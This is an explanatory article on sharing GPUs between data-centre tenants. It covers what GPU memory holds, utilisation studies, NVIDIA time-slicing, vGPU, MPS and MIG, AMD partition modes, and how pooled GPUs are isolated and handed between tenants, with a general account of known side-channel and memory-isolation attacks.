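# GPU sharing between tenants in data centres: isolation, security and scheduling

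## What a GPU holds, and why operators share it

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that applies the same operation to many pieces of data at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but AI models use the same kind of repetitive arithmetic, and data centres now train and run most large models on GPUs. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) puts the price of one NVIDIA Blackwell GPU at $30,000 to $40,000. Because GPUs are expensive and many jobs leave much of a GPU idle, operators divide them, pool them and move them between customers.

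A tenant is a customer or team whose work runs on hardware that others also use, and tenants on the same hardware are co-tenants. Tenants of a public cloud have no particular reason to trust one another, and a GPU that serves a language model holds both the model and the text its users have typed. Whether sharing is safe depends on how well the hardware and software prevent tenants from accessing one another's work.

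### One request, from CPU to GPU memory

When somebody sends a question to a chatbot, the request arrives at a host, a server with ordinary processors (CPUs), main memory and usually several GPUs. A serving program on the CPU breaks the text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model works with, and copies them as numbers into the GPU's own memory. It then launches a GPU kernel, a function that runs on the GPU in many threads at once and is unrelated to the operating-system kernel. *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, describes how a launch works on NVIDIA hardware, the subject of most published research on GPU isolation. The program specifies how many threads it wants, a library called the CUDA runtime forwards the launch to the GPU driver, and the driver sets up the threads on the GPU. One answer usually takes a great many launches.

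The threads run on streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the basic compute units of an NVIDIA GPU. An H100, a common data-centre model, has 132 of them. Each SM takes a block of threads and splits it into warps, groups of 32 threads that execute the same instruction on different data. Fetching data from GPU memory is slow, so while one warp waits, the SM runs another (Villarrubia, Costero and colleagues, 2026, *A comprehensive evaluation of spatial co-execution on GPUs*).

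Caches shorten the wait by keeping copies of recently used data close to the compute units. Each SM has a small L1 cache, and all SMs share a larger L2 cache. The H100 that Gu and colleagues tested has 50 MB of L2 cache and 80 GB of memory. Any program can time its own reads to work out whether the data came from a cache or from memory, and several known attacks on shared GPUs start from such timings.

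Before a read reaches the caches, the GPU has to translate its virtual address into a physical one. Every program on a GPU runs in a GPU context, the equivalent of a process on a CPU. Each context has its own virtual address space, so the same virtual address in two contexts leads to different places in physical memory. Page tables store the mapping from virtual to physical addresses, and because searching them takes time, the GPU keeps recent translations in small caches called translation lookaside buffers (TLBs). *Dead on Arrival* (2026) describes how the hardware handles a read. One instruction from a warp can produce up to 32 addresses. The hardware looks for each translation in an L1 TLB, then in an L2 TLB that serves the whole chip. If both lookups fail, the GPU's memory management unit searches the page tables while the warp waits. Once the physical address is known, the request goes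 to the L2 cache and, if the data is not there, to GPU memory. *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (2026) reports that on GPUs whose memory is divided into partitions, a request for data in the remote partition crosses an internal link, and the GPU then keeps a copy in the nearer part of the L2 cache.

Address translation is the main barrier between tenants. A kernel can use only virtual addresses, and the driver does not map other tenants' pages into its context. But *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the page tables are stored in GPU memory, on the same chips as the tenants' data. A tenant that managed to alter its own page tables could map any part of that memory, then read or overwrite it.

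The model processes the request in two stages. During prefill, the GPU processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value (KV) cache. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, reading those results from the KV cache instead of recomputing them. *Large-Scale LLM Inference with Heterogeneous Workloads* (2026) describes how current serving systems batch this work so that the GPU advances many active requests by one token in each short iteration. GPU memory therefore holds many people's prompts at once, even when the GPU has a single tenant. The new tokens go back to the CPU, where the serving program turns them into text.

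### What lies in GPU memory

The largest item is often the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Llama-3-70B, an openly available model from Meta with 70 billion weights, takes up 140 GB at two bytes per weight, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026). That is more than one 80 GB GPU can hold, so operators spread the model over several. The weights stay in place for as long as the model is being served. A proprietary model's weights are the obvious target for theft. A competitor or government that stole them could run the model without paying to train it, and could try to remove any safeguards the developer had added.

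The KV cache grows with every token of a conversation. For one token it holds a key and a value (hence the factor of two below) for each layer of the model and each of the layer's key-value heads, and each key or value is a list of numbers. For Llama-3-70B, with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per list and 2 bytes per number, this comes to

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token.

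A single conversation of 128,000 tokens needs 42 GB of memory. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) gives nearly the same figure, about 40 GiB, and notes what else takes up that memory, including the model's intermediate results and temporary buffers.

Prompts and outputs are tiny by comparison, at a few bytes per token, but they may contain medical questions, unreleased source code or a draft contract. They would interest a business rival, a blackmailer or an intelligence service. The GPU computes the KV cache from the same text, so an operator has reason to guard it as closely as the text. Training adds gradients, the corrections the GPU computes for each weight from a batch of examples. A rival might want them for what they reveal about the training, as might someone seeking the training data, because gradients depend on the examples in the batch.

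GPU memory also holds data unrelated to language models. Lin and colleagues extracted secret keys that cuPQC, an NVIDIA cryptography library, keeps there while it runs. The kernels' machine code is also stored there, and an attacker may prefer to change it rather than read it.

### Host, hypervisor, container and driver

An operator can run each tenant's work in a container or a virtual machine, and this choice affects what tenants share besides the GPU. A container is a restricted set of processes that shares the host's operating-system kernel with other containers. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, and software called the hypervisor isolates the virtual machines on a host from each other. Containers start faster and have less overhead, but a flaw in the shared kernel exposes all of them. An attacker normally has to find a flaw in the hypervisor,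 or in a device they share, to get from one virtual machine into another.

The GPU driver runs with the host's highest privileges. According to Lin and colleagues, it allocates GPU memory, switches between contexts, submits commands, moves data and sets up the page tables. A small processor on the GPU itself also does some of the management, running firmware that the driver trusts. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) explains that containers on one host share a single driver. With vGPU, NVIDIA's software for giving virtual machines a share of a GPU, each tenant has its own guest driver, but the guest drivers still depend on the operator's software beneath them and on the same physical chip.

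### How much of a GPU goes unused

Operators accept these shared parts because exclusive use wastes so much hardware. Estimates of the waste depend on whether one counts GPUs that are allocated, busy or efficiently used. A GPU is allocated once a scheduler has reserved it for a job, busy while something is running on it, and efficiently used only if the work fills most of its compute units, its memory or both. Published figures for "utilisation" mix these measures, which is one reason they range from 5% to above 90%.

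The largest recent study covers allocation and use alike. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*, analysed a six-month trace from 2025 of 155,410 GPUs that 81 internal departments of Alibaba share. Jobs with guaranteed resources held 68% of the GPU capacity. Cheaper jobs, which the operator may stop when a guaranteed job needs the hardware, raised the figure to 93%. By this measure the cluster was nearly full. (The trace leaves out the initial training of the very largest models, which usually runs on dedicated clusters.)

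A GPU can be reserved without running a job. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) reports that 52.7% of some 40 million execution records in the same trace never reached the point where the job could begin to compute, although the machine had enough GPUs. This figure may overstate the problem because it counts records, so a failed start of a few minutes weighs as much as a training job of several weeks. About 80% of the records also came from offline inference, where only 42% reached that point, compared with 92% of training records.

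*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) recorded the activity of 756 GPUs in an academic AI cluster every second for 31 days in February and March 2026. In jobs of two hours or more, the GPUs had no program loaded for 24% of the allocated time, for example while a job was still downloading a model. For another 15% a program was loaded but did almost nothing, and for the remaining 61% the GPU was active. A GPU could count as active with only 5% on a single measure of compute or memory activity. Idle GPUs also use electricity, especially with a program loaded. In one job, an L40S GPU drew around 110 watts with an idle program loaded, compared with 35 watts with none.

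A GPU that is reported as fully busy may be mostly idle. The usual monitoring command, nvidia-smi, reports the share of time in which any kernel is running or data is being copied. Sheinberg and colleagues show that a job using one of the 108 SMs of an A100, the model before the H100, can therefore register as 100% utilisation. They measured SM activity directly, ten times a second, on a university cluster of 319 GPUs over ten days in autumn 2024. Average compute use was 29% and memory use 16%. Half of the single-GPU jobs kept less than 5% of the SMs active on average. Use was low despite the demand for GPUs, with the median job waiting nearly two hours for one GPU and two days for several.

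*Analyzing GPU Utilization in HPC Workloads* (Sencan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) reports higher figures for the Perlmutter supercomputer, with average GPU utilisation of 72% and memory utilisation of 29% in July 2024. But these are averages of each job's peak, so a job that reached 100% for only ten seconds counts as 100%. SM activity can also overstate use, because an SM counts as active even when its only warp is waiting for data. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (Schieffer, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore also records occupancy, which is the number of active warps relative to the maximum, and the load on the arithmetic units.

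TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* gives the lowest figure in circulation for GPU utilisation, an average of 5% across clusters that run Kubernetes, the most common software for managing containers. The figure comes from a report by Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud bills and so has an interest in a low number. The same article mentions an organisation that reached 49% on its H200s.

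Which resource lies idle matters more to an operator than average use, and the Alibaba trace is the most informative on this. In online inference, where a model answers live requests, median SM use was 6% and median memory use was 30%. Generative models filled 94% of GPU memory and used 5% of the SMs, while older and smaller neural networks used 20% of the memory and 6% of the SMs. Other clusters also have spare memory. *Harvest* (2026) cites a mean of 43% memory use in a large cloud provider's inference cluster. Li and colleagues report that Alibaba's departments now rarely divide a single GPU, although a small model could in principle use the compute that a large one leaves idle. Jobs that share a GPU slow one another down, and a large generative model leaves no memory for another job. Alibaba recovers idle capacity mainly by lending whole GPUs to other jobs until their owners want them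 back.

Operators either divide a GPU among several tenants or give it to one tenant after another. Dividing a GPU makes the most sense when the models are small, and it makes more sense as GPUs grow, because a job that filled an older GPU may need only a fraction of a newer one. According to Schieffer and colleagues, NVIDIA's V100 had 80 SMs and 32 GB of memory, and the B200, three generations later, has 160 SMs and 192 GB.

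### Who might attack, and how

Security researchers classify attackers by what they can already do. Three kinds matter here, and the weakest is a co-tenant who has rented capacity and can run programs on the GPU but has no administrator access to the host. Most attacks on shared GPUs require no more access than this.

The host's operator, or an intruder who has taken over the host, has far more power than a tenant. Whoever controls the driver can normally read and change everything in GPU memory, and stronger isolation between tenants does not prevent this. Confidential computing is designed to counter this threat by running work in a hardware-protected area that the operator cannot read. Someone with physical access to the machine can do even more, such as attach probes to the wiring between chips or remove hardware.

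An attacker can also move from one position to a more privileged one. Lin and colleagues started as an ordinary user of an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that some clouds also rent out, and gained full control of the host. They assumed that error-correcting code (ECC), extra memory bits that detect or repair errors, was switched off, which they found was the default at two cloud providers.

The harm can be leakage, corruption or denial of service. Researchers stole cryptographic keys from GPU memory. They also corrupted a mathematics library on the GPU by changing one branch instruction, and the accuracy of image and language models that relied on it fell from as much as 80% to zero. A crash can be enough to deny service. Under Multi-Process Service (MPS), NVIDIA software that lets several programs run on one GPU at the same time, a fatal fault in one program's kernel makes the other programs'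 running kernels fail too. Schieffer and colleagues therefore consider MPS unsuitable for separate users.

Information can leak without anyone reading the victim's memory. A side channel is an unintended signal from which an observer infers what a victim is doing, as when lit windows show a neighbour that someone is home. A covert channel uses the same kind of signal deliberately, between a sender and a receiver who are forbidden to communicate, as when two pupils in an exam agree that one cough means "true" and two mean "false".

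One physical effect can serve as both a side channel and a covert channel. Gu and colleagues studied Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), NVIDIA's hardware feature for dividing a GPU into as many as seven instances. They found that launching a kernel in one instance slows a certain type of memory read in another. An attacker can use this as a side channel by timing its own reads to track a neighbour's launches and recognise which language model is running. A sender can use it as a covert channel by deliberately triggering the slowdown for a 1 and staying idle for a 0. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used a different mechanism to build a covert channel between MIG instances that reached about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors. Such a channel needs a cooperating program on the victim's side, perhaps a tampered software library, so its speed is a poor measure of how much data an unwitting victim leaks.

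## How one GPU is divided between tenants

Operators divide a GPU by time or by space. Division by time gives each tenant the whole chip for a few milliseconds, then switches to the next. Division by space lets several tenants run at once, each on part of the chip. On NVIDIA hardware, time-slicing and ordinary vGPU divide by time, while MPS and MIG divide by space.

### Time-slicing

By default, programs that share a GPU take turns using it. Bakita and Anderson (2025), in *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems*, traced how this works by reading the GPU's scheduling data. A program puts its kernels into streams, which are queues that run one kernel after another. The driver maps the streams onto channels, the queues from which the hardware fetches commands, and gathers the program's channels into a time-slice group. A list called the runlist holds the groups of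 all programs. The GPU loops through the runlist and gives each group a turn, 2 ms in the paper's example. When the turn ends, the GPU interrupts any unfinished kernels and switches to the next group. It switches early if a group runs out of work.

Only one program can use the SMs during a turn, even if it doesn't need all of them. When Bakita and Anderson ran YOLOv2, an image-recognition network, on an RTX 2080 Ti, it used 40% of the SMs on average and never all of them. The engines that copy data to and from the GPU typically have their own runlists, so one tenant's transfers can overlap with another's computation.

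The operator can change the length of a turn. Red Hat's *GPU Timeslicing* lists a short setting of 2 ms and a medium one of 10 ms. Longer turns mean fewer switches, but each tenant waits longer for its next turn.

With time-slicing in Kubernetes, an administrator sets how many replicas of each GPU to offer, and the scheduler assigns them to pods (groups of containers that run together) as if each were a GPU. A replica does not reserve any memory or compute for its pod. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that replicas have no memory or fault isolation, and AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* gives a similar warning about memory and compute. The pods' programs still have separate GPU contexts, so one pod cannot simply read another's data. But one pod can take nearly all of the GPU's memory, causing other pods' next allocations to fail. Some schedulers add memory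 limits to prevent this. NVIDIA Run:ai's *GPU Time-Slicing* says the company's software gives each workload a set fraction of the memory.

Sources disagree about whether time-slicing isolates faults. Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues (2024) write in *Guardian* that it does, because an illegal memory access affects only the context that made it. NVIDIA's warning is broader, probably because a bad access normally stops one program, while a more serious error can force the operator to reset the whole GPU. A cautious operator should assume that one replica can crash the others.

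### vGPU

With vGPU, each tenant gets a virtual machine with what appears to be its own GPU. The operator installs the vGPU manager in the hypervisor and chooses a size for each virtual GPU. The manager divides the GPU's memory into fixed shares. In NVIDIA's example, a 40 GB A100 becomes ten vGPUs with 4 GB each. Unlike a Kubernetes replica, a vGPU receives its memory when the operator creates it, so other tenants cannot use up that memory.

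The virtual machines still take turns on the SMs. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026) describes three policies for dividing the time. Under best effort, the default, vGPUs compete for available time. Equal share divides the time evenly among the vGPUs that are switched on. Fixed share gives each vGPU a constant portion, based on the largest number of vGPUs of that size that the GPU can hold.

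Suppose a GPU can hold four vGPUs and two are running, both with plenty of work. Equal share scheduling gives each vGPU half of the GPU's time, or a third if another one starts. Fixed share gives each a quarter however many are running, so half of the time goes unused here. Best effort, the default, wastes the least time, but NVIDIA's *Scheduling Policies* notes that it guarantees no virtual machine a minimum. An operator who has promised customers a steady speed therefore has to change the policy, and the change applies to existing vGPUs only after the vGPU manager restarts.

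The fixed shares cover memory but not the caches or TLBs, which all tenants use in turn. Jin and colleagues describe three levels of TLB on NVIDIA GPUs, one more than *Dead on Arrival* does. Each pair of SMs has the smallest TLBs, each cluster of SMs has a larger one, and all clusters share the last. Pavlidakis and colleagues state that a context switch clears the TLB, but Jin and colleagues' attack on vGPU works only because some entries survive from one virtual machine's turn to the next. Jin and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they measured it.

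### MPS

Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets tenants' programs use the GPU at the same time instead of taking turns. The operator starts a control program on the host, and when a tenant's program first uses the GPU, the driver connects it to an MPS server as a client. The clients send their kernels directly to the GPU, and the server only manages the resources they share.

Bakita and Anderson compared the GPU's scheduling data with and without MPS. Each program has its own time-slice group without MPS, but under MPS the clients' channels all join the server's group, so the hardware runs their kernels together as if they came from one program. Each channel also carries a number that selects the client's own page table. Only the driver can change that number, so the clients keep separate address spaces even while their kernels run together.

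Because MPS clients share one turn on the GPU, they can lose time to programs outside MPS. If three programs take turns of 2 ms, each gets 2 ms in every 6. If two of them become MPS clients, they share one turn and alternate with the third, so together they get 2 ms in every 4, or half of the GPU's time instead of two thirds.

An operator can set a percentage limit on each client's use of the SMs and a limit on its memory. An example in Kubernetes' *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service* gives each client 50% of the threads and 10 GiB of memory. A client that tries to allocate more than its memory limit gets an error. According to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, the compute limit caps a client's use but reserves nothing for it. Kernels from different clients may still run on the same SM.

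Bakita and Anderson used an NVIDIA patent and their own tests to work out how the GPU enforces this cap. Each client has a number of credits. The hardware deducts one when it places the client's work on a pair of SMs the client was not yet using, and returns it when the work leaves that pair. A client with no credits left can run only on pairs it already occupies. The credits limit how many pairs a client uses but do not determine which ones.

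Two clients can therefore end up sharing the same SMs while other SMs are idle. Bakita and Anderson ran three programs on a Titan V, each with a 50% limit. A light program spread over half of the SMs, a heavy one filled the other half, and a third then joined the light one. When the heavy program finished, its half of the GPU stayed idle because the other two had reached their limits and could not expand into it. This can happen when the limits add up to more than 100%, as NVIDIA recommends. Bakita and Anderson want NVIDIA to withdraw that advice.

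The percentage also doesn't prevent other kinds of contention. All clients of a server share one limit on the number of kernels that can run at once, so a client that launches hundreds of small kernels leaves fewer places for the others. MPS also doesn't limit how much memory bandwidth each client uses. In a test on an A100, a large matrix multiplication had 57% of the GPU while a program that read memory at random used the rest. The multiplication ran only slightly faster under MPS than with no partitioning, while MIG protected it best.

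Faults are the most serious problem for tenants who do not trust one another. If a client's kernel tries to read an address outside its own memory, address translation blocks the read, but every client on that GPU receives a fatal fault, with no indication of which one caused it. The server refuses new clients until all existing ones have exited, then rebuilds its GPU contexts. The fault can spread to a second GPU if one client was using both. Bakita and Anderson found that these shared crashes still occur on Hopper and Ada GPUs, the 2022 generations.

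Partly for this reason, MPS normally serves one Linux user at a time. If Alice's programs are running, Bob's programs wait until all of hers have exited. An operator can switch on a multi-user mode, but NVIDIA's *Architecture* advises doing so only where isolation between users "can be safely disregarded", so the mode is unsuitable for customers of a public cloud.

### Guardian, and what NVIDIA changed later

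Pavlidakis and colleagues designed Guardian to keep the flexibility of MPS without letting one tenant's crash bring down the others. Guardian puts all tenants' kernels into a single GPU context and separates them in software. Tenants cannot access the GPU directly. A library intercepts their calls and passes them to a trusted manager, which gives each tenant one contiguous block of GPU memory. Before a kernel can run, Guardian rewrites it so that every read and write stays inside the tenant's block.

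The rewriting is cheap because of how Guardian chooses the blocks. Each block's size is a power of two, and its starting address is a multiple of that size. The GPU can then force any address into the block with two bitwise instructions:

permitted address = (requested address AND (size − 1)) OR start.

If a tenant's block starts at 32 GiB and is 16 GiB long, an out-of-range request for the address at 50 GiB is redirected to 34 GiB. The faulty program may produce wrong results, but it accesses only its own data and causes no fault that would stop other tenants' programs.

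With the machine-learning frameworks Caffe and PyTorch, Guardian added 4 to 12% to running time over native execution, or 9% on average. It was about 5% slower than MPS, but tenants' jobs together finished 37% sooner than under time-slicing. Guardian also used less memory than MPS, which creates a context for each client. Sixteen clients holding no data used 2.8 GB under MPS and 176 MB under Guardian.

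Guardian only partly protects against hostile tenants. It does not address side channels or denial of service, and it does not yet protect some less common kinds of GPU memory, including unified memory, which the CPU and GPU share. The manager is also a new target, because an attacker who took it over would control every tenant's work.

NVIDIA has since added stronger separation to MPS itself. On GPUs from the Ampere generation (2020) onwards, an operator can create static partitions that reserve particular SMs, in blocks of eight on Hopper and newer data-centre models. Because each SM then belongs to one partition, the driver can identify which partition caused a fault. NVIDIA's *Common Tasks* explains that, from version r610, the driver stops the faulty client and lets clients in other partitions continue. NVIDIA calls this partial isolation and does not promise that it covers every failure.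 However, a busy client can no longer use SMs that another partition leaves idle.

MPS v3, a new version of the control software, adds a soft and a hard memory limit for each container. According to NVIDIA's *MPS v3 Memory Partitioning*, a container can always have memory up to its soft limit and may borrow more, up to its hard limit. If another container is still within its own soft limit but cannot get memory, the server terminates a client that has borrowed. An operator can let tenants use spare memory this way, but a tenant who borrows risks losing a running job. These limits need CUDA 13.4 or newer and do not work with MIG.

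Under NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), static partitions and memory limits deal with crashes and with clients that take more than their share of resources. Clients still share the L2 cache and memory bandwidth, so one client can slow down others or infer their activity from timing.

### MIG

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the memory system as well as the SMs. NVIDIA introduced it with Ampere and offers it on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin data-centre GPUs. The operator switches the GPU into MIG mode and then creates GPU instances from a list of permitted sizes, called profiles. An instance looks like a small GPU to a tenant's program.

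Each instance receives its own SMs, copy engines and route to memory. According to NVIDIA's *Multi-Instance GPU User Guide* (2025), the route includes ports on the crossbar (the network that connects the SMs to the rest of the chip), banks of the L2 cache, memory controllers and the address buses to the memory chips. One instance should therefore be unaffected when another floods its own cache or saturates its own memory. An operator can divide an instance further into compute instances. These have separate SMs but share the instance's memory and engines, so they suit programs that belong to one tenant.

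NVIDIA does not list the TLBs among the parts that MIG separates. If all clusters share the last-level TLB, as Jin and colleagues describe, MIG instances would share it too, unless MIG mode changes this. Instances also share other parts, and the slowdowns that Gu and colleagues measured across instances show that tenants can still affect each other under MIG.

**Dividing an 80 GB H100.** The chip has seven compute slices and eight memory slices of 10 GB each. A profile's name gives the number of compute slices and the amount of memory, so 3g.40gb has three compute slices and 40 GB. NVIDIA's *Supported MIG Profiles* lists these main options:

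| Profile | Compute slices | Memory slices | Share of L2 cache | Copy engines | Most per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1g.10gb | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 1 | 7 |
| 1g.20gb | 1 | 2 | 1/8 | 1 | 4 |
| 2g.20gb | 2 | 2 | 2/8 | 2 | 3 |
| 3g.40gb | 3 | 4 | 4/8 | 3 | 2 |
| 4g.40gb | 4 | 4 | 4/8 | 4 | 1 |
| 7g.80gb | 7 | 8 | all | 8 | 1 |

Suppose four tenants want one 3g.40gb instance, one 2g.20gb and two 1g.10gb. Together they use all the GPU's slices, with 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 for compute and 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8 for memory. Other divisions leave part of the GPU unused. Two 3g.40gb instances take all the memory, so the seventh compute slice has none and can't be used. Seven 1g.10gb instances leave 10 GB of memory unused.

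Even a division that uses every slice leaves some SMs idle. Slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, list 16 SMs for a 1g instance and 60 for a 3g instance. With 32 for the 2g instance, the four tenants get 60 + 32 + 16 + 16 = 124 of the 132 SMs, a loss of 6%. Seven 1g instances use only 112, a loss of 15%. These figures agree with Bakita and Anderson's finding that an H100 loses 6 to 15% of its compute cores under MIG, depending on the profile. On the A100, they found a 9% loss in every division. They suspect that some clusters of SMs on a chip have more working SMs than others, and that NVIDIA switches off the extra ones to make the slices identical.

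Whether a new instance fits depends on the position of existing instances as well as the amount of free memory (Denneman, 2026, *MIG Partitioning, Placement Geometry, and Stranded Capacity*). A 3g.40gb instance has to occupy one half of the memory slices. If only one 1g.10gb instance remains in each half after other tenants leave, 60 GB is free but no 40 GB instance fits. NVIDIA's *Concepts* calls this fragmentation.

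An operator cannot easily change a GPU's MIG layout while tenants are working. Pavlidakis and colleagues state that any change requires a reset of the whole GPU. NVIDIA's *Deployment Considerations* is less strict. It says that an A100 or A30 needs a reset when MIG mode is switched on, but that an administrator can then create and remove instances freely. An instance must still be idle before anyone can change it. The tool that automates layout changes in Kubernetes has a tighter limit. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with MIG*, no user's work can run on a GPU while its layout changes, so resizing one tenant's instance can mean moving all the other tenants on that GPU.

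Operators can combine MIG with the other methods. They can run MPS inside an instance, for example to let one customer's programs share it. They can also give each virtual machine a vGPU backed by its own MIG instance, so that the virtual machines run at the same time on separate hardware.

### AMD's partition modes

AMD builds its MI300X data-centre GPU from eight compute dies, and the partition modes follow these physical boundaries. In SPX mode, the whole chip appears as one GPU. In CPX mode, each die appears as a separate GPU with its own compute units and L2 cache. CPX therefore offers one small partition size, whereas MIG offers several. A second setting controls how the memory is divided. NPS1 keeps all 192 GB in one pool, and NPS4 splits it into four, so that two dies share each quarter. Dies that use the same memory also share a larger cache next to it.

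### How the NVIDIA methods compare

In the table below, D marks what NVIDIA documents and M marks what rests only on outside researchers' measurements or analysis. NVIDIA's MIG documentation still describes MPS as having no error isolation, but its newer MPS pages describe partial isolation, and the table follows the newer pages. The driver column assumes containers for every method except vGPU.

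| Method | Compute | Cache | Memory | TLB | Driver | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Whole GPU in turns (D) | Shared between turns (M) | Separate address spaces, no quota (D) | Conflicting reports on whether entries survive a switch (M) | Shared (M) | No isolation between Kubernetes replicas (D) |
| vGPU, time-sliced | Whole GPU in turns, under one of three policies (D) | Shared between turns (M) | Fixed share for each virtual machine (D) | Entries survive between turns (M) | Guest driver for each tenant, shared vGPU manager (D) | Separate contexts (D), no published test of GPU-wide faults |
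| MPS | Simultaneous, with a cap but no reserved SMs (D); clients can crowd onto the same SMs (M) | Shared (D) | Separate address spaces, optional limits, shared bandwidth (D) | Shared (M) | Shared, as is the MPS server (D) | One client's fault stops the others on that GPU (D, confirmed by M) |
| MPS with static partitions | Reserved SMs (D) | L2 shared (D) | As for MPS (D) | Last level shared (M) | Shared, as is the MPS server (D) | Partial isolation from driver r610 (D) |
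| MIG | Reserved SMs (D); launches still affect neighbours' timing (M) | Separate L2 banks (D) | Separate capacity and bandwidth (D) | Last level probably shared (M) | Shared (M) | Isolated (D) |

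## How GPUs are pooled and handed from tenant to tenant

Many operators give each tenant whole GPUs for a time instead of dividing a GPU between tenants. In ordinary servers this can waste hardware, because a job on one server cannot use an idle GPU in another. Composable infrastructure is meant to solve this. The operator keeps a pool of GPUs and attaches them to servers on demand through a switched fabric, a set of links and switches connecting the hardware. Tenants then no longer compete for the same compute units, but they still share the fabric and its control software, and they use the same GPUs one after another.

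### Four ways to reach a pooled GPU

PCI Express (PCIe) is the standard connection between a server's CPU and its devices. A GPU's PCIe connection normally leads to a single host, but a PCIe switch fabric connects several hosts to a pool of GPUs. The switch carries the hosts' commands to the GPUs and the GPUs' reads and writes of host memory. The operator's management software assigns each GPU to a host, and the host then treats the GPU as if it were installed inside. Zhong, Berger and colleagues call these switches the only viable way to pool PCIe devices across hosts today in *My CXL Pool Obviates Your PCIe Switch* (2025), but say that their cost and inflexibility keep them out of most data centres.

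Compute Express Link (CXL) is a newer standard that runs over PCIe wiring and lets processors access memory outside their own server. *Next-Gen Computing Systems with Compute Express Link* (2024) describes a CXL switch that combines memory modules into a pool that several processors can use. The switch carries memory accesses, and the operator's management software decides which host may use which part of the pool. Zhong and colleagues propose placing devices' data buffers in this pool, so that a host could use another host's device without a PCIe switch. They developed the idea mainly for network cards. If an operator did the same with GPUs, tenants' data would pass through memory that several hosts can reach, and isolation would depend on the pool's access rules.

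NVLink connects GPUs so that one can read and write another's memory much faster than over PCIe. Early servers had fixed links between particular pairs of GPUs. NVIDIA's newer eight-GPU HGX servers use NVSwitch chips, which connect every GPU to every other. NVIDIA's Fabric Manager software determines which GPUs may communicate, and a group that may do so is called a partition. In GB200 racks, NVLink also connects GPUs in different servers. NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* calls the connected servers an NVLink domain, and explains that the default partition lets all GPUs in the domain communicate. An operator with several tenants therefore has to create separate partitions.

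A tenant can also use a GPU in another server over the ordinary data-centre network. A library on the tenant's server intercepts GPU calls and sends them, with their data, to the GPU server, which runs the work and returns the results. Isolation depends mostly on the GPU server, because its software and driver handle every tenant's calls. Without encryption, anyone who controls the network could read prompts and weights in transit.

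### From one tenant to the next

When a tenant requests a virtual machine with one GPU in an HGX server, the scheduler has to find a GPU that is free and working. If the tenant wants several GPUs, they must also form a group that the fabric can connect. Otherwise, the tenant could get four GPUs that cannot all use NVLink together. *Topology-Aware Multi-GPU VM Placement* (Denneman, 2026) describes a hypervisor that picks a connectable group when the virtual machine powers on and binds those GPUs to it for its lifetime.

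The operator then programs the fabric. In a PCIe pool, this means connecting the GPU's port to the chosen host. For HGX servers, NVIDIA's Fabric Manager guide (2019, since extended to the B300) recommends controlling the switches from a service VM, a small trusted virtual machine that runs Fabric Manager. When the hypervisor requests a partition, Fabric Manager programs the switches to block access to GPUs outside it. Without this step, the GPU might have no working NVLink connection, or might keep a route from an earlier partition to a GPU that now belongs to another tenant.

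A hypervisor could also give a tenant a GPU from another tenant's partition if it misidentifies the GPU. On H100 and later servers, Fabric Manager lists each GPU by a physical number and leaves its PCIe address blank, so the hypervisor has to match the two. NVIDIA recommends checking the switches' routes with an audit tool whenever a partition starts or ends, but the tool does not work on B200 and B300 servers.

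The hypervisor also has to limit which host memory the GPU can reach. A GPU can read and write host memory without the CPU copying each byte, which is called direct memory access (DMA). An input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) translates the addresses a device uses and allows only those the host's system software has approved. A tenant with passthrough controls the GPU directly and can program it to access any address. Without the IOMMU, the tenant could use the GPU to read or overwrite the memory of the hypervisor and every other virtual machine on the host.

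However, the IOMMU checks only the traffic that reaches it. It sits on the CPU's side of the PCIe connection, and a PCIe switch below it may send requests directly from one device to another. Operators often want these peer-to-peer transfers, for example to let a network card write directly to GPU memory. But if the two devices belong to different tenants, one tenant may be able to read or change the other's data. To prevent this, an operator can make the switch send all peer-to-peer requests through the IOMMU, which slows them down, or put only one tenant's devices below each switch. NVIDIA also tells operators not to let a tenant's other devices reach the NVSwitches, because those devices could bypass restrictions that the hypervisor enforces only on the CPU.

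Nazaraliyev and colleagues describe address translation services, a PCIe feature that lets a device ask the IOMMU for a translation once and store it, bypassing repeated checks. The device then sends physical addresses, which the IOMMU does not translate again. A GPU with altered firmware might send addresses it never received from the IOMMU, so an operator who enables this feature has to trust the GPU's firmware too.

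Once the host's driver is detached, the hypervisor can pass the GPU through to the virtual machine, where the tenant's own driver controls it. If both drivers were attached, they could send conflicting commands. The steps depend on the hardware. On an A100 server, the hypervisor resets the GPU and lends it to the service VM, where Fabric Manager sets up the GPU's links. The hypervisor then starts the tenant's virtual machine without resetting the GPU again, because that would leave the links inactive. On H100 and later servers, the hypervisor has Fabric Manager activate the partition and then starts the tenant's virtual machine, without lending the GPU to the service VM.

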